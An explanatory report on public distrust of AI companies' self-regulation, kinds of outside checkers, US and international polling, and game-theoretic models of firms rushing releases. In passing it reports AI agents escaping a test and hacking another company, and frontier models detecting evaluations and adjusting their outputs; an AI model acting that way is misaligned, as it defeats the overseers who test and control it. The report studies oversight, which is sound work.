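# Public distrust of AI companies' self-regulation and the case for independent oversight

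## What self-regulation and independent oversight mean

Self-regulation means that a company or an industry writes its own rules, checks its own compliance and decides its own penalties. Most of the rules for building the most capable AI systems were made this way. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Polls find that most people do not trust these companies to police themselves, and legislators, researchers and some of the companies' own executives now call for outside checks. Such a check can be anything from a consultant paid by the company to a court, and an argument for one kind is not necessarily an argument for another.

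### Four terms

Self-regulation in AI rests mainly on safety frameworks, documents in which companies state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI and gave developers' voluntary policies the lowest marks, because the developers define what safety means, test themselves against that definition and interpret the results. The marks are one analyst's judgement, and he also credited the developers with investing more in safety than any law required.

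A voluntary commitment is a public promise, often to a government, that carries no specific legal penalty for breach. President Trump and executives of six companies signed one, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company agreed to run internal controls on its models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The Accord is not a law, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company that skipped a step would face no set penalty.

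Third-party assessment covers any test, evaluation or audit of an AI system or company by outsiders, whether or not they can compel a change. For example, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts that review among the first audits to reach even the lowest of its four levels of assurance. The paper defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims, which is much broader than a test of one model.

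Much of what is called independent oversight has a more modest aim than judging a developer's safety claims. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, lists "supplementation" among the purposes of outside assessment, meaning that outsiders mainly contribute specialist knowledge or extra staff during a busy period of testing. Buck, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates assessors who generate facts, for instance by testing a model for dangerous capabilities, from assessors who analyse existing evidence, as METR did with the sabotage report. Testers can miss a capability, while analysts can reason well and still be wrong because their evidence is incomplete.

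Independent oversight is a narrower term for checks by a body that the company does not control and that has access to evidence and some power to act on it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, oversees medical devices that contain AI. According to Rost, it had authorised more than 1,250 of them by early 2025. Manufacturers must submit evidence of safety and efficacy before sale, and afterwards the FDA can issue recalls, demand label changes or withdraw authorisation. Most of these devices are narrow systems whose performance the agency's reviewers can still judge, and none uses generative AI, so the example does not show whether such oversight would work on a frontier model.

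### From the safety team to the court

Checkers differ in how far they stand from the company. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) in Washington, grades assessments from low to high independence. The grade depends on whether the developer controls which systems come under examination, what questions the examiner may put, and whether the findings come out. Six kinds of checker matter here, from nearest to farthest:

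1. An internal safety team, whose members test models and report to the company's managers.
2. The board of directors, which can dismiss those managers but learns much of what it knows from them.
3. An auditor the company hires. The Accord relies on this kind, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) records an agreement that the signatories would each have one by 31 December 2026.
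4. An auditor someone else assigns. A government or an accrediting body picks the auditor, and the company has to let it in. The Accord sets up nothing of this sort.
5. A regulator, meaning a public agency with powers under a statute, such as the FDA.
6. A court, which usually acts after somebody has complained of a harm, and which can order payment or forbid a practice.

A checker further from the company is freer of its interests but usually sees less of the evidence, so the list does not run from worst to best. Insiders have privileged access that, as Bogen says, allows thorough self-assessment and leaves a trail of documents for later examiners. At the far end of the list, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* on COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Rost recounts that the vendor kept the method as a trade secret and the judges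 could not verify it. The court still had the authority to restrict the program's use, and it required that sentencing courts receive written warnings about the program's limits and barred them from treating its score as the deciding factor.

### Three questions to put to any checker

Checkers are better distinguished by who appoints and pays them, what they can see, and what they can compel the company to do than by how far removed they are from it.

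An overseer's need for access to information and the power to act on it resembles an idea Rost takes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, that accountability requires information about conduct, a forum where the company must justify that conduct, and a judgement with consequences. The case for adding financial independence comes from financial auditing, where Brundage and colleagues read the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who draw most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Many assessors are small organisations, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes them as vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they evaluate. Even an assessor that takes no fee may need the developer's goodwill to get access again.

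What a checker can see ranges from the public product to the whole company. Most outside evaluators get only the access that ordinary users have, according to Brundage and colleagues, whose four levels of assurance give a rough idea of what each further step buys:

| Level | What the auditor does | What it can catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works for a few weeks, largely on the company's word | Glaring gaps between policy and documents | Any deliberate concealment |
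| 2 | Gathers direct evidence over months | Sloppiness, flattering selection of test results | Hidden systems, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Has continuous access to all relevant activity for years | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Adds checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | Determined, well-funded cheating | Wholly new methods of evasion |

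They estimated that an engagement costs very roughly $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level and $1 million or more at the next. In January 2026, they did not yet consider either of the top two levels feasible.

Checkers also differ in how much power they have. A checker may be able to advise, publish, withhold a certificate that customers want, order a change, or stop a release. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, shows why a checker's power should be assessed separately from who appoints and pays it. The government appoints and pays the institute, and some developers have given it early access to their models. But it cannot make a developer hand over a model, change one or delay its release, so Rost rates it as failing on the power to correct. Its work is closer to third-party assessment than to independent oversight.

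A company appoints and pays its own safety team, and can also close it. Rost observes that no accountability mechanism came into play in mid-2024 when OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which had worked on keeping future AI systems under human control. A safety team can see more than any outsider because it has access to unreleased models, training records and the colleagues who made the decisions. Managers can still narrow its remit, and Brundage and colleagues mention pressure on such teams to sign off early to meet a launch date. The team can compel only what management allows. That power has some value, since several developers have delayed or restricted releases because of internal tests, but a manager who took the team's advice last time is free to reject it next time. The safety team therefore has excellent access but no independence and only the power management gives it, which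 is nearly the reverse of the court's position in *Loomis*.

### The case for independent oversight in four premises

Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the organisation Humane Intelligence, gave the usual complaint in a keynote that Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarises: companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". That is a description, and it becomes an argument only with some further claims:

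1. Companies gain from early release while others bear part of the harm.
2. Outsiders cannot see the risk for themselves.
3. Promises without penalties give way when they become costly.
4. An outside body with independence, access and authority would do better.

The case for independent oversight depends on all four claims. If companies bore all the consequences of their mistakes, self-interest would make them careful. If outsiders could see the risk, customers and insurers could punish a careless developer without an auditor's help. Voluntary commitments might be enough if companies kept them under pressure. And if outside bodies did no better than the companies, the other three claims would describe a problem that independent oversight couldn't fix.

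The harm to others is an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside a transaction and the company causing it does not pay for it. Brundage and colleagues see a conflict because a firm competing on capability, speed and market position also decides when its own system is too risky to release. Measuring how strongly competition affects that decision would take an economic model, but the relevant evidence is easy to describe. The premise would be supported by a release that went ahead over the objections of safety staff because a rival was about to launch, or by damage to bystanders for which the developer never paid. Expensive delays that no law required would count against it, as would lawsuits or insurance premiums large enough to make the developer pay for the harm. The effect of reputation is harder to classify. One disaster can set back a whole industry, as the Three Mile Island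 accident did for nuclear power, and this gives every company a reason to be careful. But rivals that did nothing wrong share that loss, so the company at fault still does not bear all of it.

The premise about sight concerns information asymmetry, meaning that the company knows much more about its system's risks than the public or the regulator does. Hazards that staff knew about, and that everyone else learned of from a leak or an accident, would support it. It would look weaker if researchers using only the public product regularly found the same faults, or if published safety reports held up whenever someone with inside access checked them. The company may also be unable to see the risk. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised that they were being evaluated, with accuracy reaching 80 per cent, and adjusted their outputs. Disclosure would have ended the secrecy around COMPAS,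 but it cannot reveal a risk that the company has not seen. Such findings weaken both the premise that the company knows more than the public and the hope that an auditor with full access would know better than the company.

A company's record of keeping promises is informative only when keeping them meant losing time, money or a lead over a rival. If companies mostly kept their word in those cases, the premise is wrong. Breaches and convenient rewordings support it, though a company may revise a rule because the rule was badly made. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025 in ways that outside observers described as a weakening, and Rost stresses that no external body could demand a justification. This shows a lack of accountability but does not establish a motive. To tell whether a revision is a correction or a retreat, one has to look at the timing, the stated reasons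 and what competitors were doing.

The claim that an outside body would do better is a comparison, so evidence about only companies or only auditors can't settle it. The outside body need not be a government. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors under public supervision, arguing that governments struggle to keep the necessary experts and that unsupervised private auditors would drift into "compliance theater". They also report evidence that outside testing can help: British and American government testers found safety issues before release, which the developers then fixed. But CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) acknowledges that it is still very hard to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. The British government's own *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists quality, skills and access to information among the problems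 of the outside assurance market. Legal authority can also exist without being put into practice. Rost notes that by early 2025 only three of the EU's 27 member states had designated both of the national authorities that the EU AI Act requires.

This last premise becomes impossible to refute if defenders of oversight can dismiss every auditor that failed as never truly independent. Defenders of self-regulation can likewise dismiss every company that broke a promise as never truly committed. Answering the three questions about a checker before looking at how the case ended avoids this problem, because an overseer with independent funding, deep access and real authority that still missed a disaster then counts against the premise. The same method cannot resolve a second problem, which is that the most capable AI systems in Rost's comparison are overseen by the weakest institutions. He acknowledges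 that his six cases cannot show whether weak institutional design or the systems' capability causes the trouble. If capability is the cause, better institutions will help less than their advocates expect.

### Distrust is not evidence of insufficiency

None of the four premises is about public opinion. A survey can establish that people distrust self-regulation, but only the conduct of the institutions involved can show that it is insufficient.

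Public trust can be lower or higher than performance warrants. The 2008 milk scandal in China produced distrust that spread across companies, an effect that Brundage and colleagues say can persist for years, so a firm may lose the public's confidence because of a competitor's conduct. In financial auditing, the public trusts a check too much. It believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors see their task as much more modest, a difference the profession calls the expectations gap. Evidence that the public distrusts AI companies therefore does not support the four premises, or vice versa. Distrust still matters politically, because voters can demand new institutions whether or not the old ones have failed.

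## What polls show about public trust in AI companies

Polls about AI companies measure four opinions that headlines often combine: distrust of the companies' leaders, support for rules, support for independent checks, and trust in government to carry them out. Most Americans distrust the leaders, want rules and like the idea of independent checks. But according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), more Americans doubt that the US government can regulate AI effectively than doubt that US companies will develop and use it responsibly.

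### The companies and their leaders

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, found that 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, another 29% said "not so much", and only 3% had a lot. In a four-day online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The poll had a margin of error of 3 percentage points.

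Both polls followed OpenAI's disclosure over the summer that its AI agents had escaped a test and hacked another company, so respondents may have been more alarmed than usual. But the distrust predates that disclosure. Between 17 and 23 February, Pew Research Center found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Pew's question covers any US business that uses AI, so the gap between its 59% and Quinnipiac's 74% does not show that distrust rose during the year. Quinnipiac also asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers hardly changed.

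Most people with an opinion also suspect AI companies' motives when the companies ask for regulation. The survey firm Verasight questioned 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June about the rules that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 43% thought the proposals mainly served the companies, while 9% thought they mainly protected the public. Another 15% thought they did both equally, and 33% said they did not know enough to judge.

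### Rules and independent checkers

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, which doesn't necessarily follow from distrusting AI companies. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026, asking whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In the center's report, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 65% answered "too little" and 8% "too much". Those answering "too little" included 77% of Democrats, 53% of Republicans and 43% of the people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, so the demand for regulation doesn't come only from those who dislike the technology.

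In Quinnipiac's best-known result, 86% support requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development, while 9% oppose it. A company could still test itself against standards it did not write and announce that it had passed, so this result does not show support for an independent checker.

Verasight asked about mandatory third-party review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment, and 89% were in favour and 11% against. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project in which 72% said independent experts should test AI systems before release, 48% said the government should and 37% said each company should. The shares add up to well over 100%, so many people wanted more than one tester. Because the same people were asked about each tester, the 24-point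 lead of independent experts over the government is better evidence of a preference for independence than answers to a question about independent review alone.

None of these questions mentioned who would appoint or pay the reviewer, so respondents may have understood "independent" differently. Many might count an auditor whom the company chooses and pays, as under the White House Accord, as a third party. The polls are clearer about which powers respondents support. In the Verasight survey, 80% would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk, and 89% would make companies publish their safety-test results.

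### Doubts about government

Pew's February survey found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Doubt fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and people who lean Republican, but rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and those who lean Democratic. A Democrat was president in 2024 and a Republican in 2026, so the most likely explanation is that many people were judging the administration in office rather than the capacity of federal agencies. Doubt about companies shifted in the same directions but by less, falling from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rising from 59% to 65% among Democrats.

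A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, published on 8 October 2026, found that few Americans think either party has an advantage in handling AI, and that 67% disapprove of President Trump's handling of it. Yet about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

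Support for the government is higher when the only alternative is a company. Verasight asked who should generally have the final say when the two disagree about safety, and 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies, and 35% were unsure. Democrats and Republicans chose the government at almost the same rate. In *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), Verasight also asked about a dispute then under way between the government and Anthropic over the safety of a new model. Among all adults, 30% trusted the government more to judge whether the model was safe, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Republicans preferred the government by 38% to 9%.

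These results are compatible with Pew's. Pew asked about confidence in each institution separately, while Verasight made people choose between them, and someone who doubts both can still prefer that the government make the final decision. Legislators who read only Verasight's poll will overestimate trust in a federal regulator, and those who read only Pew's may conclude, contrary to Verasight's figures, that people would rather leave the matter to the companies.

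The table sets the most comparable American results side by side.

| Opinion | Poll | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of companies | Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September 2026 | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% little or none, 24% some or a lot |
| Distrust of companies | Pew Research Center, 17–23 February 2026 | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% little or none |
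| Support for rules | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 17 February–20 March 2026 | Has the government done enough to regulate AI? | 65% too little, 8% too much |
| Support for rules | Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September 2026 | Require independent safety standards, even if slower | 86% for, 9% against |
| Support for an independent checker | Verasight, 18–19 June 2026 | Require third-party review before deployment | 89% for, 11% against |
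| Trust in government as checker | Pew Research Center, 17–23 February 2026 | Confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 67% little or none |
| Trust in government as checker | Verasight, 18–19 June 2026 | Final say in a safety dispute | 49% government, 16% companies |

### No agreement on the institution

People who want oversight but doubt the government might want some other overseer. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) explored this possibility in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. They surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 through a panel run by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Respondents first rated how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 78% gave six or more and 48% gave ten.

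The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. Respondents chose one answer from a randomly ordered list: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary, or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most popular single answer. Among people who picked an institution, more than half chose one of the two kinds of partnership. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but respondents could equally have chosen it because they distrusted everyone on the list. The survey data do not distinguish between the two.

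They also estimated how the odds of choosing each institution over "none of the above" varied with other attitudes, holding age, sex and income constant. For each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership were about 23% higher, the odds of choosing the US government were 12% higher, and the odds of choosing private firms were about 9% lower. For each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI, the odds of choosing the US government were about 14% higher and the odds of choosing private firms were 11% higher. Rivalry with China seems to draw people towards American institutions, including the companies.

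Sargent and colleagues chose the phrase "manage and operate" because people find it more concrete than the structure of governance. But running a system and checking it are different jobs, which limits what the study can show about oversight. Someone might want a partnership to run advanced AI and a separate body to inspect the partnership. The study is better evidence that people have not settled on an institution than that they want a particular kind of auditor.

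Just Capital, a non-profit that studies corporate conduct, got similar results in a later online poll of 1,000 adults on 18 August 2026. Its write-up, *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, reports that 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each model release could be evaluated more carefully. No proposed monitor came near majority support. A federal agency like the FDA drew 23%, a coalition of industry leaders 18% and an international board of industry experts 13%, while 20% were unsure. The write-up attributes these figures to daily AI users, but they probably describe all respondents, because elsewhere it puts support for the coalition at 18% among all adults and 29% among daily users. The sample was not random, so no margin of error can be calculated.

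In an earlier survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which advocates restrictions on advanced AI, asked who should determine how the technology develops. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ranked above technology companies. This suggests that people value science and independence, but it does not yet amount to a mandate for a particular body.

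### Other countries

In an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, Americans were the least likely to trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The survey ran from 21 March to 4 April 2025 and is included in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In the United States, 31% trusted their government, compared with an average of 54% across all 30 countries. The figure was 32% in Japan, 39% in Great Britain, 76% in Indonesia and 81% in Singapore. An argument for private auditors that rests on distrust of government would therefore carry little weight in countries such as Singapore.

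The level of trust depends on the question asked. In Pew's spring 2025 international survey, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, 13 points more than in the Ipsos survey. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to do so, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Among Americans, 43% trusted the EU, almost as many as trusted their own government.

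In December 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, published a nationally representative poll in Britain. TechRound reports that 89% of respondents supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and that 84% feared the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest. That fear is close to what political scientists call regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. To address it, a regulator would have to be independent of ministers as well as companies.

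The institute has taken a side in the debate. In the opinion article *Great public expectations*, its Imogen Parker called for AI that is "safe before sale" and complained that the Labour government had not yet proposed the binding rules its manifesto promised. Hersey (2025) noted that the poll appeared a day after the technology minister had effectively dismissed a general AI bill.

An earlier British survey, NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence*, gave a less lopsided result. In it, 58% said an independent regulator should ensure that AI is used safely, while adults under 45 leaned towards oversight by the companies. The two surveys probably measure different things, because it is easier to approve of a regulator that a pollster proposes than to pick one from several options. The result of Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, a poll of 2,911 British adults in December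 2025, falls between the two, with 78% wanting the AI Security Institute, or a similar body, to have real powers to make AI systems safe.

### How wording moves the answers

YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a daily question from 13 November, is a neutral question about trust that mentions neither a danger nor a policy. For its *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), the advocacy group Demand Progress first asked 2,000 adults whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, "for instance" to develop nuclear or biological weapons or to blackmail users. It then asked whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, and 76% said yes. The first question had already made respondents think of weapons of mass destruction, and the second didn't mention that it may be impossible to prove such a system safe.

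Polling by another advocacy group, the AI Policy Institute, shows how much support depends on the form of the question. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from volunteer online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to "no regulation" by 78% to 8%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. When asked simply whether they supported or opposed federal national-security testing, 59% supported it. The "no regulation" option was a weak alternative because it placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Company-led standards are much closer to what the companies defend, so the 62% to 24% result is more useful for judging self-regulation.

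The same survey asked people whether they agreed with three statements, and between 82% and 86% agreed with each. Questions like these are prone to agreement bias, the tendency of some respondents to agree with whatever statement they are given. The bias may not explain the whole gap between these results and the forced-choice ones, because the statements concerned loss of control and an off switch, which may be more popular ideas anyway. But the forced-choice questions are more reliable, and majorities still favoured oversight in those.

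Leaving out a "don't know" option also inflates support. Verasight's question on safety-test disclosure reported four answers, from strong support to strong opposition, which together covered all respondents. When other questions in the same survey let respondents avoid taking a side, between a third and more than half did so. The 89% who supported independent review probably include many people who had never considered the matter and found it reasonable.

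Many Americans say they know little about AI. In March 2026, 34% told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they knew "just some" about it and 19% "hardly anything". Experience with chatbots may not help much. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) surveyed 5,154 adults in July 2026, and one of its researchers concluded that use seems to raise confidence considerably faster than knowledge. Low knowledge makes people's answers about methods less reliable, such as whether third-party testing is better than publishing results. It matters less when they are asked whom to trust, because people decide every day whether to trust doctors and banks whose work they cannot check.

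The polls suggest that most people would still support safety rules if the rules delayed AI development. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% accepted independent standards "even if it slows down" development. When Gallup made people choose, 80% favored maintaining rules on AI safety and data security even if capabilities develop more slowly, and 9% favored the fastest possible development with fewer rules. They chose this way even though 79% of people in the same survey thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

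More people support developing AI quickly to compete with other countries than support speed for its own sake. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that asked which mattered more, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. In the Just Capital survey, 33% said that more competition from Chinese models would be a major problem if development paused, and 40% said the same about losing technological or military dominance. In an AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half rated competition with China as highly important, well below the share who said the same about keeping AI under human control. The argument about competing with China therefore has considerable support, but not from a majority in any of these surveys. Comparing separate polls can't isolate the effect of mentioning China, but researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen halves of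 one sample the same proposal with and without the mention.

Verasight tested whether a politician's name changes support for an AI bill. It described to respondents a bill that would make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, and told only some of them that the idea came from Senator Bernie Sanders. With his name attached, support fell from 69% to 64% overall and from 59% to 48% among Republicans. The drop among Republicans suggests that the bipartisan majorities for AI regulation could shrink once the parties take opposite sides on an actual bill. The high support for such a drastic proposal is also a reason to interpret the poll results cautiously, because some respondents may back almost anything that would rein in AI companies.

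The drawbacks in these questions are also rather abstract. None of the questions included a higher price, a lost job or a delayed medicine. An Ipsos and Google survey that Stanford HAI cites comes closest: 58% of respondents worldwide prioritized advances in science, medicine and other fields, while 41% prioritized protecting industries through regulation. Protecting an industry from disruption is a different aim from preventing a catastrophe, so this result does not refute the other polls, but it does show that support for regulation depends on its purpose and what it displaces.

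### From a majority to a policy

The polls can support an argument from consent. Frontier developers impose risks on people who never agreed to them, and those people are entitled to a say in who controls the risks, whether or not they could design a safety test. Support from large majorities in both parties gives legislators permission to act and makes it harder for companies to claim that the public is content with self-regulation. The public's limited knowledge of AI doesn't defeat this argument, but it does mean that voters have asked for a check without choosing its form.

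Demand for oversight is harder to measure, because a poll counts a weak preference the same as one that would change a vote. A finding of 86% support for a standard does not show how many people would vote against a senator for opposing it. The Straits Times noted in September that little federal action had followed calls from both left and right.

Public distrust and majority support for oversight are opinions, not evidence that self-regulation has failed or that oversight would work. The questions about independent review also didn't specify an auditor, a budget or a level of access, and the success of a review depends on these details.

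Public opinion bears on one aspect of an overseer's design, its distance from the president. The reversal in Pew's results suggests that a regulator closely tied to the White House would lose one party's confidence whenever the presidency passed to the other party. This favours a more independent body, such as an agency with protected leadership or a set of licensed private auditors, though the polls give little reason to prefer one to the other. The choice of institution matters because, as Sargent and colleagues warn, people who support oversight may still resist a technically sound system if they distrust the institution that runs it.

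## How commercial pressure can work against safety

A company whose managers care about safety can still spend too little on it. Part of the harm may fall on outsiders, buyers may be unable to tell a careful product from a careless one, and a company that slows down to test may fall behind its rivals. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) applied this economic reasoning to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, while all three worked at OpenAI.

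### Externality, information and competition

Ordinary markets reward safety to some degree. Customers who know that a product is dangerous pay less for it or buy another, and its maker risks lawsuits, new regulation and damage to its reputation. Askell and colleagues argue that in a well-functioning market with perfect information, companies would invest the right amount in safety.

This incentive is weaker when a product can harm people who did not buy it, which economists call an externality. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault. Faulty brakes endanger drivers, who can choose another make, but also pedestrians, who had no part in the sale. Similarly, the courts are the customers for a program such as COMPAS, but its errors mostly harm defendants. A lawsuit can make the company pay afterwards, but only up to what the company and its insurers can afford.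 Anthropic raised this problem in its S-1, the document that American companies file before they first sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Even harm to customers may not affect the price, because few buyers can judge how safe a complex AI model is, just as few airline passengers can judge aviation software. Waiting to see which products fail is a bad plan if the first failure is irreversible. The company may also misjudge the risk and unintentionally invest too little in safety. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning in Anthropic's filing that the company may not discover some of a model's capabilities until after release.

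Competition can push a company to accept less safety than it would otherwise choose. If the first company to release a product earns the most, every week of testing weakens a company's market position. When one company cuts its testing, its rivals fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs. They may end up in the same positions as before, but with riskier products. Competition doesn't always hurt the public like this. A price war is also bad for the companies in it, but customers get lower prices.

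### A worked example

Suppose two firms, A and B, have each built a new model and must choose between testing it fully and releasing it early. The profit figures below are invented.

| | B tests fully | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 4, B gets 14 |
| **A releases early** | A gets 14, B gets 4 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

If company B tests, company A earns 14 by releasing early and 10 by testing. If B releases early, A earns 7 by also releasing early and 4 by testing. A therefore does better by releasing early whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release early and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had tested.

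Now suppose that each early release also has a 5% chance of causing 400 in harm to outsiders, or 20 on average. When both firms test, the total for everyone is 20. When one releases early, the firms earn 18 between them and outsiders lose an average of 20, for a total of minus 2. When both release early, the firms earn 14 and outsiders lose an average of 40, for a total of minus 26. The firms still make the same choices as before because outsiders bear all of the harm.

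Both firms would gain from an agreement to test, but each would gain more by breaking it. So an executive can sincerely ask for rules that bind everyone and still refuse to slow down alone. Anthropic's position in 2026 fits this pattern. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown, but in his blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the company would not slow its own development unless the rest of the industry did too.

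### How large a penalty has to be

If a firm that releases early has a chance p of being caught and paying a penalty F, early release costs it an average of pF. Against a rival that tests, early release is worth 14 − pF and testing is worth 10, so testing is better once pF exceeds 4. Against a rival that releases early, early release is worth 7 − pF and testing is worth 4, so testing is better once pF exceeds 3. Testing is therefore better in both cases when pF exceeds 4, which requires a penalty above 20 if p is 0.2, but only above 5 if p is 0.8.

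When pF is between 3 and 4, each firm prefers to do the opposite of the other, so one tests and the other releases early. A weak penalty can therefore put the careful firm at a disadvantage while its rival treats the penalty as a cost of doing business.

F could be a fine, but lost customers, a lawsuit or the resignation of valued staff would affect the calculation in the same way. Self-regulation is enough whenever a company with no outside checker expects to lose more than it gains by releasing early. In the example, the gain is at most 4.

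Customers and courts usually react to an accident, but in this example an accident happens only 5% of the time. To deter early release, the loss after an accident would have to exceed 80, which is eight times what a firm earns when both test. A court could impose that loss by making the firm pay more than a fifth of the 400 in harm. But a firm whose assets and insurance come to less than 80 cannot lose that much, whatever the court orders. An inspector who can detect the missing tests doesn't have to wait for an accident, and if the chance of detection is 80%, a penalty just above 5 is enough to deter early release.

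The three questions about checkers correspond to parts of this calculation. What a checker can see affects p, and what it can compel affects F. Who appoints and pays it also affects p, because a checker that depends on the firm may find the problem and not report it.

### When trust is enough

The example assumes that being first is worth a lot, which may be wrong. Askell and colleagues point out that later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some studies find this advantage larger than the leader's. Suppose the payoff for releasing early while the other firm tests is 9 instead of 14. A now does better to test if B tests (10 rather than 9), but still does better to release early if B does (7 rather than 4). A should therefore test if it is more than 75% confident that B will.

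In this version, an outside check can work without punishing anyone, because it only has to convince each firm that the other is testing. A promise might work just as well if the other firm believed it.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" argues that a company cooperates when it expects to do better by being careful than by being careless, given how likely it thinks others are to be careful. Cooperation is therefore more likely when companies trust each other, when they gain more if everyone is careful, when the outcome is worse if no one is, when a careful company loses little if others cheat, and when cheats gain little. Cooperation is also easier when companies compete repeatedly, because they can retaliate against a cheat, but very fast progress could make the contest more like a single round.

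Figures from Anthropic's filing suggest that newness is valuable in AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter. The article also notes that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long, and that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A company that delays a release therefore risks losing a large part of its sales, but one that rushes may gain a lead of only a few months. This evidence does not settle which of these matters more for real companies.

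### More racers and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a race between any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everybody, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

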